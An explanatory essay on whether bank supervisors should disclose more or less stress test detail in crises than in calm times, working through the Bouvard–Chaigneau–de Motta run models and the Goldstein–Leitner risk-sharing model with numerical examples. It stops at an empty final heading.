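# Whether stress tests should reveal more or less during financial crises than in calm times

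## What a stress test reveals and how publishing it can help or harm

A bank stress test is a supervisor's estimate of how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical severe downturn and how much capital it would have left. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs such a test every year, and the European Central Bank and the Bank of England run their own.

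Most bank supervision happens out of public view. American examiners grade each bank's general condition from 1 to 5, and only the bank's top management sees the grade, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks?* (2014). In 2009, however, the Federal Reserve published stress test loss estimates for individual banks during a financial crisis. Congress later required publication but let regulators decide the level of detail, according to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*. Regulators could therefore disclose different amounts in a crisis and in calm times, a policy known as state-dependent disclosure. Economists disagree about whether they should disclose more in a crisis or in calm times.

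### From scenario to shortfall

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, made up of $90 billion in loans to households and companies and $10 billion in cash. Depositors supply $65 billion of its funding, other financial institutions lend it $25 billion for a few weeks at a time, and the remaining $10 billion is capital.

The supervisor starts with a scenario, a hypothetical path for the economy. Suppose that over two years unemployment doubles, property prices fall by a third, and a tenth of the bank's loans go bad, costing it $9 billion. Over the same period, the bank earns $2 billion from interest and fees after running costs. The net loss of $7 billion reduces the owners' capital from $10 billion to $3 billion, which is 3 per cent of the $100 billion of assets the bank started with. If the minimum capital ratio is 4.5 per cent, the bank is $1.5 billion short.

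The bank can close the gap by recapitalising, which means raising new capital from private investors or the state. Another $1.5 billion today would leave it with $4.5 billion of capital after the imagined recession. It can also shrink by giving up loans and other assets. If it cut all its assets in the same proportion, and its losses and earnings fell by that proportion too, it would have to give up about $13 billion, leaving about $87 billion, to reach a ratio of 4.5 per cent. Much of the worry about bad results in bad times is that banks will shrink instead of raising capital.

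A real stress test is more complicated. In the scenario that the Federal Reserve (2026) used for its latest test, unemployment rises 5.5 percentage points to 10 per cent, share prices fall 58 per cent and commercial property loses 39 per cent of its value. When it released the scenario, the Federal Reserve (2026) said that it was not a forecast. Across 32 banks, projected losses were $708 billion, and the combined capital ratio fell from 12.8 per cent to a low of 11.2. (The ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less.) First Citizens had the weakest result in the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026). Its projected revenue after running costs was $6.5 billion, far less than the $14.5 billion it would have to set aside for bad loans, and its ratio fell from 11.2 to 6.7 per cent, still above the 4.5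 per cent minimum.

### Severity, leniency and informativeness

A supervisor makes at least three choices in designing a stress test, and people who call for a "tough" or "credible" test tend to conflate them. Severity is how bad the scenario is. Leniency is how easily a weak bank passes, which depends on both the scenario and the pass mark. Informativeness is how much the published result helps outsiders tell one bank from another. It depends heavily on whether the supervisor publishes nothing, a total for the whole system, a pass or fail for each bank, or each bank's figures.

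Suppose there are only two banks, North and South. A severe scenario would leave North with a capital ratio of 8 per cent and South with 3 per cent. A mild one would leave North with 10 per cent and South with 7 per cent.

| Scenario | Pass mark | Published | What lenders see | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 9% | Pass or fail | Both fail | Strict, uninformative |
| Severe | 4.5% | Pass or fail | North passes, South fails | Fairly strict, informative |
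| Severe | 2% | Pass or fail | Both pass | Lenient, uninformative |
| Severe | 2% | Bank figures | Both pass, with 8% and 3% | Lenient, informative |
| Mild | 4.5% | Pass or fail | Both pass | Lenient, uninformative |

Even under a severe scenario, therefore, every bank will pass if the pass mark is low enough and fail if it is high enough. In either case, the grades alone don't help a lender choose between North and South.

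The 2026 American results resemble the fourth row. All 32 banks stayed above the minimum, so a pass-or-fail list would have hidden the differences between them. Individual ratios ranged from 6.7 per cent at First Citizens to 32.2 per cent at the broker Charles Schwab. A system total would have hidden nearly as much, since the combined ratio fell by 1.6 points while that of DB USA, Deutsche Bank's American arm, fell by more than 8.

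A stress test can become milder in one respect and harsher in another. Between 2025 and 2026, the Federal Reserve made the fall in national output milder (4.6 per cent instead of 7.8) and the fall in commercial property prices harsher (39 per cent instead of 30). Which year's test was tougher therefore depends on whether a bank holds mostly office loans or credit card debt. The Federal Reserve also designs its scenarios to counteract the economic cycle, with a harsher shock when the economy is strong, so severity already varies with the state of the economy regardless of disclosure.

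Publishing a stress test's method is separate from publishing its results. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams study a regulator who must decide whether to show banks the models behind the test. Banks game the models if they know them, but may avoid socially useful lending for fear of failing if they don't. The regulator can fix the second problem by making the test easier rather than revealing the models, although some disclosure may still be worthwhile. In September 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6 to 1 to seek public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

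### How publication helps, and how it does damage

Publishing stress test results discourages banks from taking risks, because they expect investors who can see those risks to charge them more for funding. Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, give the example of the American savings and loan associations of the 1980s. These lenders paid depositors variable interest rates that had risen above the fixed rates they earned on old mortgages. They recorded the mortgages at their original value, so the losses appeared only gradually. Reporting market values would arguably have exposed the problem years earlier and made it cheaper to resolve. Publication also makes it harder for supervisors to quietly go easy on a failing bank.

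The statistician David Blackwell showed in a theorem published in 1951 that a single person deciding under uncertainty never does worse, on average, with more detailed information. The theorem seems to favour disclosure, but Goldstein and Sapra point out that it assumes one decision-maker and facts that do not react to the decision. Neither assumption holds for banks, because they have many creditors who watch each other, and their managers change their behaviour when they know what outsiders will see.

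Rollover risk is the danger that short-term lenders will refuse to renew their loans to a bank. In a run, many lenders withdraw at once, each partly because he expects the others to. Suppose the institutions that lent $25 billion to the bank described earlier all want their money back this month. The bank has $10 billion in cash and must raise the other $15 billion by selling loans. If hurried buyers pay 60 cents on the dollar, it must sell $25 billion of loans to raise $15 billion, and the $10 billion loss wipes out its capital. The run has ruined the bank even though no borrower has missed a payment, so the lenders who feared this were right to withdraw early.

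The damage can spread through a fire sale, in which forced selling pushes prices down and causes losses for others holding the same assets. The market now values a second bank's similar loans at 60 cents too, even though that bank has not had a run.

Some evidence suggests that lenders react when information becomes public, even if they already know it. Until 1998 Argentina's public credit registry showed lenders' assessments only of borrowers who owed more than $200,000. It then announced that it would open the files on 540,000 smaller borrowers. Hertzberg and colleagues, whose work Goldstein and Sapra describe, studied lenders who already had bad information about one of these smaller borrowers. These lenders learned nothing new from the announcement, but credit to the borrowers still fell, presumably because each lender expected the others to pull back once they saw the file. A bank's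 short-term creditors have the same motive to pull back when they expect others to, though banks differ from company borrowers in many ways.

Withholding stress test results can also do harm by causing adverse selection, a market failure in which buyers who cannot judge quality offer a price that sellers of good assets refuse. If a strong bank's shares are worth $110 and a weak bank's are worth $70, investors who cannot tell which is which might offer $90. The strong bank declines to sell at that price, and investors who realise this cut their offer to $70.

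Yet giving strong and weak banks the same published result, known as pooling, can also be useful, because outsiders then judge the banks by their average. A lender who would refuse a bank he knew to be weak may well lend to both if he sees only that both passed. Pooling can break down through adverse selection when banks know their own condition and the strong ones see that they would do better if judged separately.

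The Hirshleifer effect, named after the economist Jack Hirshleifer, is the loss of insurance opportunities when news reveals who will suffer before anyone has arranged the insurance. For example, two banks might agree that whichever escapes losses next year will help the other. But if a supervisor first announces which bank will be hit, the other has no reason to sign. Even if the announcement is accurate, both banks would have opposed it before they knew the result.

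### Designing a test to influence its readers

If full disclosure and silence both have drawbacks, a regulator may look for something in between, and economists have a general theory of how to do so. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information. The persuasion is "Bayesian" when the audience knows how the information is produced and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. The sender doesn't lie or deceive the audience, and influences it only by choosing, before the facts are known, a rule for which message to send given each possible set of facts.

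In the standard example, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion*, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. The judge initially believes that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report its outcome honestly.

The same arithmetic works for banks. Suppose there are 100 banks, 30 sound and 70 weak, and lenders will renew their loans to a bank only if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of being sound. If the regulator publishes nothing, each bank has a 30 per cent chance of being sound, and lenders abandon all 100. If it publishes everything, only the 30 sound banks keep their funding. But if it passes every sound bank and 30 randomly chosen weak ones, and lenders know this rule, each passing bank has a 50 per cent chance of being sound. Lenders then renew their loans to all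 60, twice as many as under full disclosure.

Whether it is wise to keep 30 weak banks going depends on how much harm a failure would do and how a weak bank would use the money. The scheme also works only if the regulator can commit to a disclosure rule, which means keeping to it after seeing the results. Passing one more weak bank may seem harmless at that point, but it would leave only 30 of the 61 passing banks sound, a little under half, and lenders who suspect this will refuse to lend to any of the 61.

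### Four meanings of "bad times"

Writers on stress tests often say that disclosure should depend on whether times are good or bad, but they do not all mean the same thing by this.

Sometimes "bad" means that the average bank is weak. In the example just given, if 60 of the 100 banks had been sound, lenders would have renewed with every bank without any information, so the regulator's problem arises only because the average is low. Other models concern correlation, the degree to which banks get into trouble together. If two banks have both lent heavily on office towers, a bad result at one suggests that the other is weak too, and neither can do much to insure the other.

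"Bad times" can also mean that investors or the government have little money to support weak banks. When private capital is scarce, the bank that is $1.5 billion short may find no investors at a tolerable price and shed $13 billion of assets instead. When public finances are weak, the government cannot offer a credible backstop, meaning public money or guarantees ready for banks that a test shows to be weak. A supervisor that names a failing bank then cannot promise that anyone will rescue it.

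In a deep crisis all four conditions may hold at once, but some can hold without the others. A government with strong finances can have weak banks, and investors can be short of money even when banks are sound. Two economists can therefore give opposite advice about "a crisis" and each be right about the case they have in mind.

Some, including Goldstein and Leitner in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, argue that supervisors should reveal more in bad times than in normal ones, because investors who cannot tell sound banks from weak ones may desert them all. Others argue that tests in bad times should be less detailed or more lenient, because bad results force banks to sell assets and cut lending when the economy is least able to withstand it.

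## Theory: naming the sound banks to stop a run on all of them

If investors are about to pull their money from every bank, a regulator who names the sound ones may at least save those. In *Transparency in the Financial System*, Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta (2012) modeled when naming banks works better than silence. They revised the model for publication in 2015 and reached a different conclusion about how a regulator would behave in practice. In both versions, "bad times" means that the average bank is weak.

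### Why investors stay or leave

In the 2012 model, investors put money into banks, which invest it for the long term. A share p of the banks are sound and earn a return of μ + δ, while the rest are weak and earn μ − δ. Before the investments mature, investors choose whether to leave their money in or take it back without interest, which exposes the banks to rollover risk.

A bank must break up long-term investments to repay investors who leave, and those who stay bear the cost. If a fraction l of investors leave, the return to the rest falls by c × l. Suppose μ is 6 per cent, δ is 4 per cent and c is 14 per cent. If everyone stays, a sound bank earns 10 per cent and a weak one 2 per cent. If half of the sound bank's investors leave, the others earn 3 per cent. If nearly all of them leave, the last few lose about 4 per cent.

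An investor in the sound bank should therefore stay if everyone else stays and leave if everyone else leaves. Either outcome can sustain itself, and the same is true at the weak bank. If a theory allows both outcomes, a regulator cannot use it to predict whether publishing results would make a run more likely. To get a single prediction, Bouvard and colleagues use a global game, in which each investor has slightly different information. Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, had already applied this approach to bank runs. They argued that self-fulfilling beliefs lead to only one outcome when people act on noisy signals and cannot be certain what others will do.

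Each investor receives a private and slightly inaccurate estimate of μ, and so of what a given bank will earn. Someone whose estimate puts the bank's return below zero will leave whatever the others do. Someone whose estimate is just above zero expects that many others have probably seen a figure below zero and will leave, so he leaves too. That gives people with slightly higher estimates a reason to leave, and so on upwards. Someone whose estimate is above 14 per cent will stay even if everyone else leaves, which gives people with slightly lower estimates a reason to stay, and so on downwards. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff.

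An investor at the cutoff expects about half of the others to have seen worse news and to leave, which would cost him c/2. When the private estimates are very precise, investors therefore stay if the bank's expected return is at least c/2, or 7 per cent in the example, and otherwise they run. *Bank Failures* (2026) describes the same kind of cutoff, which lies between the return at which a bank is insolvent even without a run and the return at which it could withstand any run.

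The model has a single outcome only if investors' private estimates are precise enough relative to what they all know in common. If their common knowledge of μ is too precise, they can coordinate again, and both outcomes are possible. A public announcement could cause this by adding to common knowledge. In the model it does not, because the regulator reveals only which banks are better than others, which adds nothing to what investors know about μ.

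### When silence works and when it fails

Suppose first that everyone knows p, but only the regulator knows which banks are sound. It can publish each bank's type or publish nothing.

If it publishes, investors stay with the sound banks, whose 10 per cent return exceeds the 7 per cent cutoff, and run on the weak ones. The weak banks' investors get their money back but earn nothing, so the banking system earns p × 10 per cent.

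If the regulator is silent, every bank looks average. The return investors expect is μ + (2p − 1)δ, because a share p of banks earns δ more than μ and the remaining 1 − p earns δ less. Investors stay with every bank if

μ + (2p − 1)δ ≥ c/2.

Subtracting μ, dividing by 2δ and adding a half gives the share of sound banks at which silence begins to work:

p* = (c/2 − μ)/(2δ) + 1/2.

With the example's figures, p* is (7 − 6)/8 + 1/2 = 0.625. The regulator should disclose below this threshold and stay silent above it.

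| Share of sound banks | Expected return of an average bank | System's return under silence | System's return under disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| 0.65 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| 0.6 | 6.8% | 0 (run on every bank) | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 6.0% | 0 (run on every bank) | 5.0% |

Silence keeps all the banks alive at 0.8 because a sound bank has 3 percentage points to spare above the cutoff. Pooling it with a few weak banks uses up some of that margin, but not enough to make its investors run, and the weak banks survive. At 0.5 there are too many weak banks for the margin to cover, so silence makes the sound banks fail too.

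Mistakenly disclosing just above the threshold sacrifices weak banks that would have added about 0.75 percentage points to the system's return, while mistakenly staying silent just below it loses about 6.25 points. A regulator unsure which side of the threshold it is on should therefore lean towards disclosure, at least with these figures. The gap would be smaller if the failure of weak banks hurt the sound ones, as it does in a fire sale, but in this model a run damages only the bank it hits.

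The threshold p* depends on the cost of early withdrawal, c, and on general profitability, μ. If c rises from 14 to 16 per cent, investors worry more that others will withdraw, and p* rises from 0.625 to 0.75. If μ instead rises from 6 to 6.5 per cent, p* falls to about 0.56.

Disclosure stops helping if c goes above 20 per cent, because the cutoff then exceeds 10 per cent and investors run even on banks they know to be sound. Bouvard and colleagues set this case aside because they doubt people would argue so intensely about transparency if it made no difference. That is a weak reason to ignore the worst panics. In Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests*, Chaigneau describes disclosure as a first step that shifts pressure from the strongest banks to the weakest. He says the regulator should then be ready to intervene with either a credible programme for raising private capital or government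 assurances.

Bouvard and colleagues find that diversification by banks is a poor substitute for withholding stress test results at the right times. Suppose that p is 0.5 and each bank keeps half its money in its own type of asset and spreads the rest across all types. After disclosure, the better banks earn 8 per cent instead of 10, because they hold some poor assets. The worse banks still suffer runs, and the good assets they hold are lost too. The system earns 4 per cent instead of 5. If every bank diversified completely, all would earn 6 per cent and all would face a run.

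When banks hold more liquid assets, withdrawals do less damage, so investors are less inclined to run and the regulator can stay silent even when a smaller share of banks is sound. But liquid assets earn less, and each bank gives up earnings on its own holdings while the regulator's policy depends on the average across banks. If investors cannot see how liquid an individual bank is, each bank has a reason to hold too little and rely on the others. The paper therefore argues for compulsory liquidity requirements.

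### When only the regulator knows how bad things are

The example so far has assumed that investors know how many banks are sound. Early in a crisis, the regulator may know this before they do. Suppose investors think p, the share of sound banks, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. On average half of the banks are sound, so an average bank's expected return is 6 per cent. This is below the 7 per cent cutoff, so investors would run if the regulator never disclosed anything.

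The regulator can do better if it can commit to a rule before it learns p. Suppose it promises to disclose only when p is below some level k. If it then discloses nothing, investors can infer that p is between k and 1. The average of those values is (1 + k)/2, and substituting this for p in the formula for an average bank's return gives 6 + 4k per cent. Investors stay if this is at least 7 per cent, so k must be at least 0.25.

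If k were lower, the regulator would stay silent in so many bad states that investors would run whenever it did. A higher k would expose weak banks needlessly. The best rule is therefore to disclose only below 0.25, compared with a threshold of 0.625 when investors knew p.

Under this rule, the regulator stays silent in both good times and fairly bad ones, so investors can't tell from its silence which they are in. For example, investors would run on every bank if they knew that p was 0.3. Because they know only that p is above 0.25, they stay, and the system earns 4.4 per cent instead of the 3 per cent it would earn under disclosure. Averaged over all values of p, the system earns about 5.6 per cent under the rule, compared with about 5.1 per cent when investors know p and 5 per cent when the regulator always discloses.

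Whenever p is below 0.25, the regulator is tempted to break its promise to disclose, because disclosure has itself become bad news. As soon as the regulator announces that it will publish results for each bank, investors know that fewer than a quarter of the banks are sound. Suppose p is 0.2. If the regulator discloses as promised, the system earns 2 per cent. If it quietly breaks the promise, investors assume that p is above 0.25 and stay with every bank, and the system earns 3.6 per cent.

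Investors can work this out too. If they expect the regulator to stay silent whatever it finds, they learn nothing from its silence, go back to expecting 6 per cent, and run. Bouvard and colleagues conclude in the 2012 paper that, without commitment, the regulator must always disclose when μ is below c/2. It does so even when p is 0.8 and silence would have saved the weak banks, because silence no longer reassures investors.

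When μ is at least c/2, an average bank is safe if investors learn nothing, and the 2012 model has two possible outcomes but does not determine which will occur. The regulator may never disclose, or it may always disclose because investors would take unexpected silence as a sign of serious trouble. Disclosure does not vary with the state of the banking system in either case, so the regulator cannot follow the policy that looked best when everyone knew p.

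### Why the published version finds too much silence

*Transparency in the Financial System* (Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta, 2015) reaches what looks like the opposite result. In this version, the regulator still discloses when the average quality of banks falls below a threshold, but the threshold is too low, so the regulator stays silent in more situations than it would have chosen in advance. This extra silence, which the paper calls excess opacity, makes a run on the whole system more likely.

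The difference comes from what investors know. In the 2012 model without commitment, they learn about p only from what the regulator does. In the main case of the 2015 model, they also receive their own fairly precise but imperfect information about the state of the banking system. In a very bad state, the regulator can then expect many investors to run on their own information even if it stays silent, so it has a reason to disclose. In a moderately bad state, silence may still prevent a run.

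When the regulator considers staying silent in a slightly worse state, it weighs only the benefit in that state and ignores that doing so makes silence less reassuring in every other state. Investors who know that a silent regulator may be hiding a worse situation are quicker to run whenever it is silent. This is the same temptation as in 2012. If investors have no other evidence, silence stops reassuring them at all, and the regulator ends up always disclosing. Silence still reassures investors a little when they have some evidence of their own, and the regulator uses it too often.

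Bouvard and colleagues also find that the commitment problem gets worse when investors' own news is extremely imprecise. The regulator may then lose the ability to vary disclosure with the state of the system, much as in the 2012 paper.

The main 2015 case seems closer to a real crisis, in which investors can watch share prices, loan defaults and the wider economy without knowing everything the supervisor knows. It implies that supervisors will tend to disclose too late. Delay may be especially harmful when confidence is very low. *Informational Puts* (2024), a more general study of how to keep people cooperating when each is watching the others, finds that a designer must then provide precise information early, because waiting makes the task harder. When people are less pessimistic, the designer can stay silent, provided they believe it would supply information if cooperation began to fail.

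One partial remedy is to publish a total without naming banks. In the 2015 paper, a regulator that can credibly do this tends to reveal what it privately knows about the overall situation. A regulator with good news wants to publish it, so investors assume the worst of one that publishes nothing. In the example above, a regulator could announce p alone whenever it was at least 0.625, and investors would stay with every bank. Below that level, announcing p alone would cause a general run, so the regulator would have to name the sound banks as well. The threshold and the average return of about 5.1 per cent are then the same as when everyone knows p. Bouvard and colleagues similarly predict that regulators will publish only totals after a moderate shock and bank-by-bank results after a large one.

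Another remedy Chaigneau suggests, according to the Smith School of Business, is to copy the independence of central banks. In the early 1980s, economists worried that central banks would promise low inflation and then cut interest rates to boost growth. Independence from political pressure helped make the promise believable. The parallel is imperfect because the regulator in the model is tempted to stay silent by its own wish to save weak banks, not by outside pressure, and an independent regulator would share that wish. A legal duty to publish on fixed dates would stop the regulator from acting on this temptation, but it would also remove the option of silence in good times.

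If a regulator must choose one policy in advance for all conditions, the choice depends on μ and on how likely investors are to find out p for themselves. With μ at 6 per cent, permanent disclosure is better whatever that likelihood, since it earns 5 per cent on average and permanent silence earns at most about 3.2. If μ is 8 per cent and nothing else changes, disclosure earns 6 per cent on average. Silence earns 8 per cent if investors never learn p and about 5.9 per cent if they always do, so silence is better unless they have at least a 97 per cent chance of learning it.

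Always disclosing results therefore causes more frequent runs than never disclosing them, but those runs hit a few banks rather than potentially all of them. Bouvard and colleagues infer that regulators should disclose more in countries where financial news travels quickly. They also expect a regulator to withhold information at the start of a crisis, when few investors know how bad things are and conditions may soon improve, and to disclose more once the news is spreading. They see the same logic in the European debate of 2010, when hard-pressed Spain wanted to publish stress test results and stronger Germany was reluctant.

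### How much depends on the assumptions

In the 2012 model every run is wasteful, because even a weak bank earns 2 per cent if its investors do not run. The argument for silence in good times depends on this. Suppose δ is 7 per cent instead of 4, so sound banks earn 13 per cent and weak banks lose 1 per cent. When p is 0.8, silence still prevents a run, and the system earns 10.2 per cent. Disclosure closes the weak banks, and the system earns 10.4 per cent. Disclosure is also better at every other value of p, except when all banks are sound and there is nothing to disclose.

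Bouvard and colleagues recognise that some banks may deserve to close in a crisis, which they say strengthens the case for disclosure in bad times but otherwise leaves their message much the same. That is right if weak banks lose money only in bad times. If some also lose money in good times, as the savings and loan associations of the 1980s did for years, silence then keeps them open at a cost, and the case for varying disclosure becomes much weaker.

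History gives some reason to doubt that runs mainly destroy healthy banks. *Bank Run Exposure in a Paycheck-to-Paycheck Economy with Loss-Averse Depositors* (2026) describes newspaper evidence on more than 3,000 American bank runs between 1863 and 1934. Many of these runs did not end in failure, and whether a bank failed seems to have depended largely on its underlying weakness. In the standard theories, by contrast, a run always makes the bank fail, as *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026) points out. Runs can also hit strong banks, sometimes after bad news unrelated to them, but a solvent bank can survive by paying out withdrawals, raising capital or giving evidence of its health.

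If sound banks can often survive a run, staying silent in bad times does less harm than the example's drop from 5 per cent to nothing suggests. And if the banks that fail are mostly insolvent, silence in good times saves little of value. Yet some of the ways banks survive runs look very much like disclosure. In the late nineteenth century, American banks belonged to clearinghouses, associations that regularly inspected their members and lent to them during runs. A clearinghouse that vouched for a member it had inspected was doing roughly what the model recommends, and it had money to back its word. Lending between banks can also prevent self-fulfilling runs directly. *Bank Failures* shows that a deeper interbank market narrows the range of banks that a run alone can ruin.

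The model also assumes that the regulator never lies about a particular bank. There is a good argument for this when investors know p. If they know that 50 of 100 banks are sound and the regulator lists 51, they will know the list is wrong. The regulator could therefore pass off a weak bank as sound only by calling a sound one weak, which would save a bank earning 2 per cent instead of one earning 10. The argument fails once only the regulator knows p, because investors no longer know how long the list should be. Bouvard and colleagues then have to assume that the regulator cares enough about its reputation to report honestly, even though it cannot be trusted to keep a promise about when to report. Pereira (2021), in *Rollover risk and stress test credibility*, drops this assumption and lets the regulator distort results at a cost.

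Finally, the regulator in the model must reveal every bank's type or none. The authors concede that it could instead expose only some of the weak banks and pool the rest with the sound ones, as the regulator did in the earlier persuasion example. This produces a higher return in their own model. If 50 of 100 banks are sound, the regulator needs to name only 20 of the weak ones, because 62.5 per cent of the other 80 are then sound. The system earns 5.6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under full disclosure.

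The regulator would still reveal more as conditions worsened. If only 30 banks were sound, it would have to name 52 weak ones to protect the other 48. When investors know p, they can check that number, and they would immediately run on the unnamed banks if the regulator named too few. When only the regulator knows p, investors cannot check it. Bouvard and colleagues argue that a rule giving the regulator this much discretion would then be harder to carry out, because the regulator would again be tempted to make the banking system look healthier than it was.

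## Theory: revealing part of the results so that banks can still share risk

Even in the run model, a regulator does better by naming some of the weak banks than by naming all of them or none. Goldstein and Leitner build their theory around such partial disclosure, letting the regulator sort banks into any groups it likes. The danger in their model is that banks will be unable to insure themselves against a bad outcome, rather than a run as such.

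### A bank that needs enough cash

In the model, a bank owns a risky asset that will pay θ + ε. A stress test can forecast θ, while ε is an unforeseeable random shock that averages zero. The bank can keep the asset until it pays, or sell it beforehand to competing buyers, who offer what they expect it to pay. If the bank ends up with at least 1 in cash, it earns an extra r. This threshold could represent a debt that the bank must repay to stay in business, the minimum cost of a profitable project, or the level of cash below which its lenders run.

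This cliff at 1 shapes the bank's attitude to risk. If buyers offer 1.1, the bank sells, because selling guarantees the extra income while keeping the asset exposes it to a bad shock. If they offer 0.9, selling guarantees that the bank falls short of 1, so it keeps the asset and hopes for a good shock. Selling at 1 or more is therefore a simple form of insurance. The results are much the same if banks insure each other, provided that the random shocks within each group of banks cancel out.

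The regulator commits to a grading rule in advance, and buyers value each bank at the average for its grade.

### Five banks

Suppose five banks have assets worth 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4, ignoring the random shocks for now. Each bank needs its 1 before its asset pays, so it has to sell the asset (a variation Goldstein and Leitner also consider). Everyone knows the five values, but only the regulator knows which bank has which.

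If the regulator reveals nothing, buyers offer every bank the average value, 0.9, so none gets the 1 it needs. If it reveals every bank's value, each bank sells for its own value and two are saved. But if it names only the bank worth 0.4, the other four are worth 1.025 on average, and selling at that price saves them all. Together, the two strong banks are worth 0.5 more than they need, while the banks worth 0.7 and 0.9 are 0.4 short, so selling at a common price transfers enough of the surplus to cover the shortfall.

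If every value is 0.2 higher, the average rises to 1.1. All five banks survive if the regulator reveals nothing, because each can sell its asset for 1.1. Only three survive if it reveals every result, because the banks with assets worth 0.6 and 0.9 can no longer sell them for the 1 they need. This is an example of the Hirshleifer effect, in which disclosure removes the insurance that banks would have gained by selling at the average price.

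| Change to every value | Average value | Saved by silence | Saved by full disclosure | Saved by the best grouping | Banks named as weak in that grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 1.1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| +0.1 | 1.0 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Silence works as long as the average is at least 1. Below that, the regulator has to name more banks as conditions get worse. Full disclosure is better than silence in bad times, but it is never the best policy in this example.

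In good times, silence achieves the best outcome, but some forms of disclosure do equally well. With the higher values, the regulator could announce that the banks worth 0.6, 0.9 and 1.6 form one group and those worth 1.1 and 1.3 form another. The groups average about 1.03 and 1.2, so all five banks still sell for at least 1. Disclosure does harm only when it leaves a weak bank in a group whose average is below 1.

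The same reasoning limits what the regulator can reveal in bad times. In their 2013 first draft, Goldstein and Leitner note that extra detail about the failing banks does no harm, but that the regulator must not give more detail about the banks that pass. Some of the passing banks are weak and can sell for 1 only while buyers cannot identify them.

A strong bank would want to disclose that detail itself. The bank worth 1.4 sells for 1.025, so it would gain 0.375 by proving its value to buyers. The other three passing banks would then sell for their average value of 0.9, and all would fall short. Goldstein and Leitner suggested in 2015 that a regulator might therefore want to stop banks from publishing detailed results of the stress tests they run on themselves.

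### Which weak banks to rescue

When the surplus of the strong banks cannot cover every weak one, the regulator has to choose. With random shocks back in the model, and banks still ignorant of their own values, it passes every bank worth at least 1 and ranks the others by

G(θ) = Pr(ε < 1 − θ) / (1 − θ).

The numerator is the chance that the bank would fall short if it kept its asset, which is the benefit of rescuing it. The denominator is the amount of other banks' surplus that the rescue uses up. The regulator rescues the highest-ranked banks first and continues down the ranking until the surplus runs out.

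If the shocks follow a normal or uniform distribution, the ratio is highest for the banks just below 1, so the best rule is a cutoff that fails the weakest banks, as in the five-bank example. With other distributions, the best rule can pass a weaker bank and fail a stronger one. Suppose three banks are worth 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3, and the shock is +0.2 three times in four and −0.6 otherwise. The strongest bank has 0.3 to spare, enough to bring either of the others up to 1 but not both. The bank worth 0.9 has a 75 per cent chance of reaching 1.1 without help, while the bank worth 0.7 cannot reach 1 even with a good shock. The regulator should therefore pass the weakest bank and fail the middle one.

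The regulator can also count the harm that a bank's failure would do to the rest of society. This raises the numerator for banks whose failure would be especially damaging, which Goldstein and Leitner compare to the "too big to fail" argument.

### When banks know their own value

So far, the bank worth 1.4 has accepted 1.025 because it did not know it was worth more. In the second version of the model, each bank knows its own θ, and a strong bank has a reservation price, the lowest price it will accept. If the bank can wait for its asset to pay and there are no shocks, that price is the asset's full value. Strong banks will then not subsidise weak ones, and disclosure does not change the outcome.

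Random shocks give a strong bank a reason to accept less, because a sale protects it from falling below 1. Its reservation price is

θ − r × Pr(ε < 1 − θ),

or 1 if that is higher. The amount subtracted is the extra income that the bank expects to lose by keeping its asset.

If the five banks have their original values, r is 0.7, and the shock is equally likely to add or subtract 0.7, each bank has an even chance of reaching 1 by keeping its asset. The bank worth 1.4 would lose an expected 0.35 of extra income by keeping its asset, so it will sell for 1.05 or more. The bank worth 1.1 will accept 1. If the regulator names only the weakest bank, buyers would have to pay 1.025 for each of the other four banks' assets, which is their average value, and the strongest bank would refuse. The remaining three are worth only 0.9 on average, so no bank can sell for 1, and adverse selection has eliminated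 the insurance.

The regulator can still save the same four banks by using two passing grades. It gives the higher grade to the banks worth 1.4 and 0.7, which average 1.05, and the lower one to the banks worth 1.1 and 0.9, which average 1. The bank worth 0.4 fails the test and needs a good shock to survive.

The regulator saves surplus by putting the bank worth 0.7, rather than the one worth 0.9, with the strongest bank in the group that sells for 1.05. If the 0.9 bank went there instead, the banks worth 1.1 and 0.7 would average 0.9 and could not sell for 1. Bringing the 0.9 bank up to a price of 1 takes 0.10 of surplus, and bringing it up to 1.05 takes 0.15, which is 50% more. For the 0.7 bank, the amount rises from 0.30 to 0.35, which is only about 17% more.

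As a result, the bank worth 0.7 sells for more than the bank worth 0.9. Economists call such a rule non-monotone, because the grade does not always rise with the bank's strength.

Private knowledge also weakens the case for silence in good times. If every value is again raised by 0.2, the strongest bank is worth 1.6 and will not sell for less than 1.25, which is more than the average of 1.1. The other four banks average 0.975, which is below the threshold, so silence fails even though the average of all five is above it. The regulator can save all five by grouping the bank worth 1.6 with the one worth 0.9, for an average of 1.25, and the other three together, for an average of 1.

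In general, revealing nothing is enough only if the average is at least the strongest bank's reservation price. This condition is easier to meet when banks lose a lot by falling short. If r were 1 instead of 0.7, the bank worth 1.6 would accept 1.1, and revealing nothing would again be enough.

It is also harder for the regulator to commit here. Suppose there are 100 banks of each of the original five types. Once the banks worth 1.4 have agreed to join the higher group, the regulator could slip 16 of the weakest banks into it, and the group's average would still be just above 1. Strong banks that expect this will refuse to join. Goldstein and Leitner suggest that the regulator could guarantee payments within the group or offer convincing evidence of the group's average.

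### Pairing the weakest with the strongest

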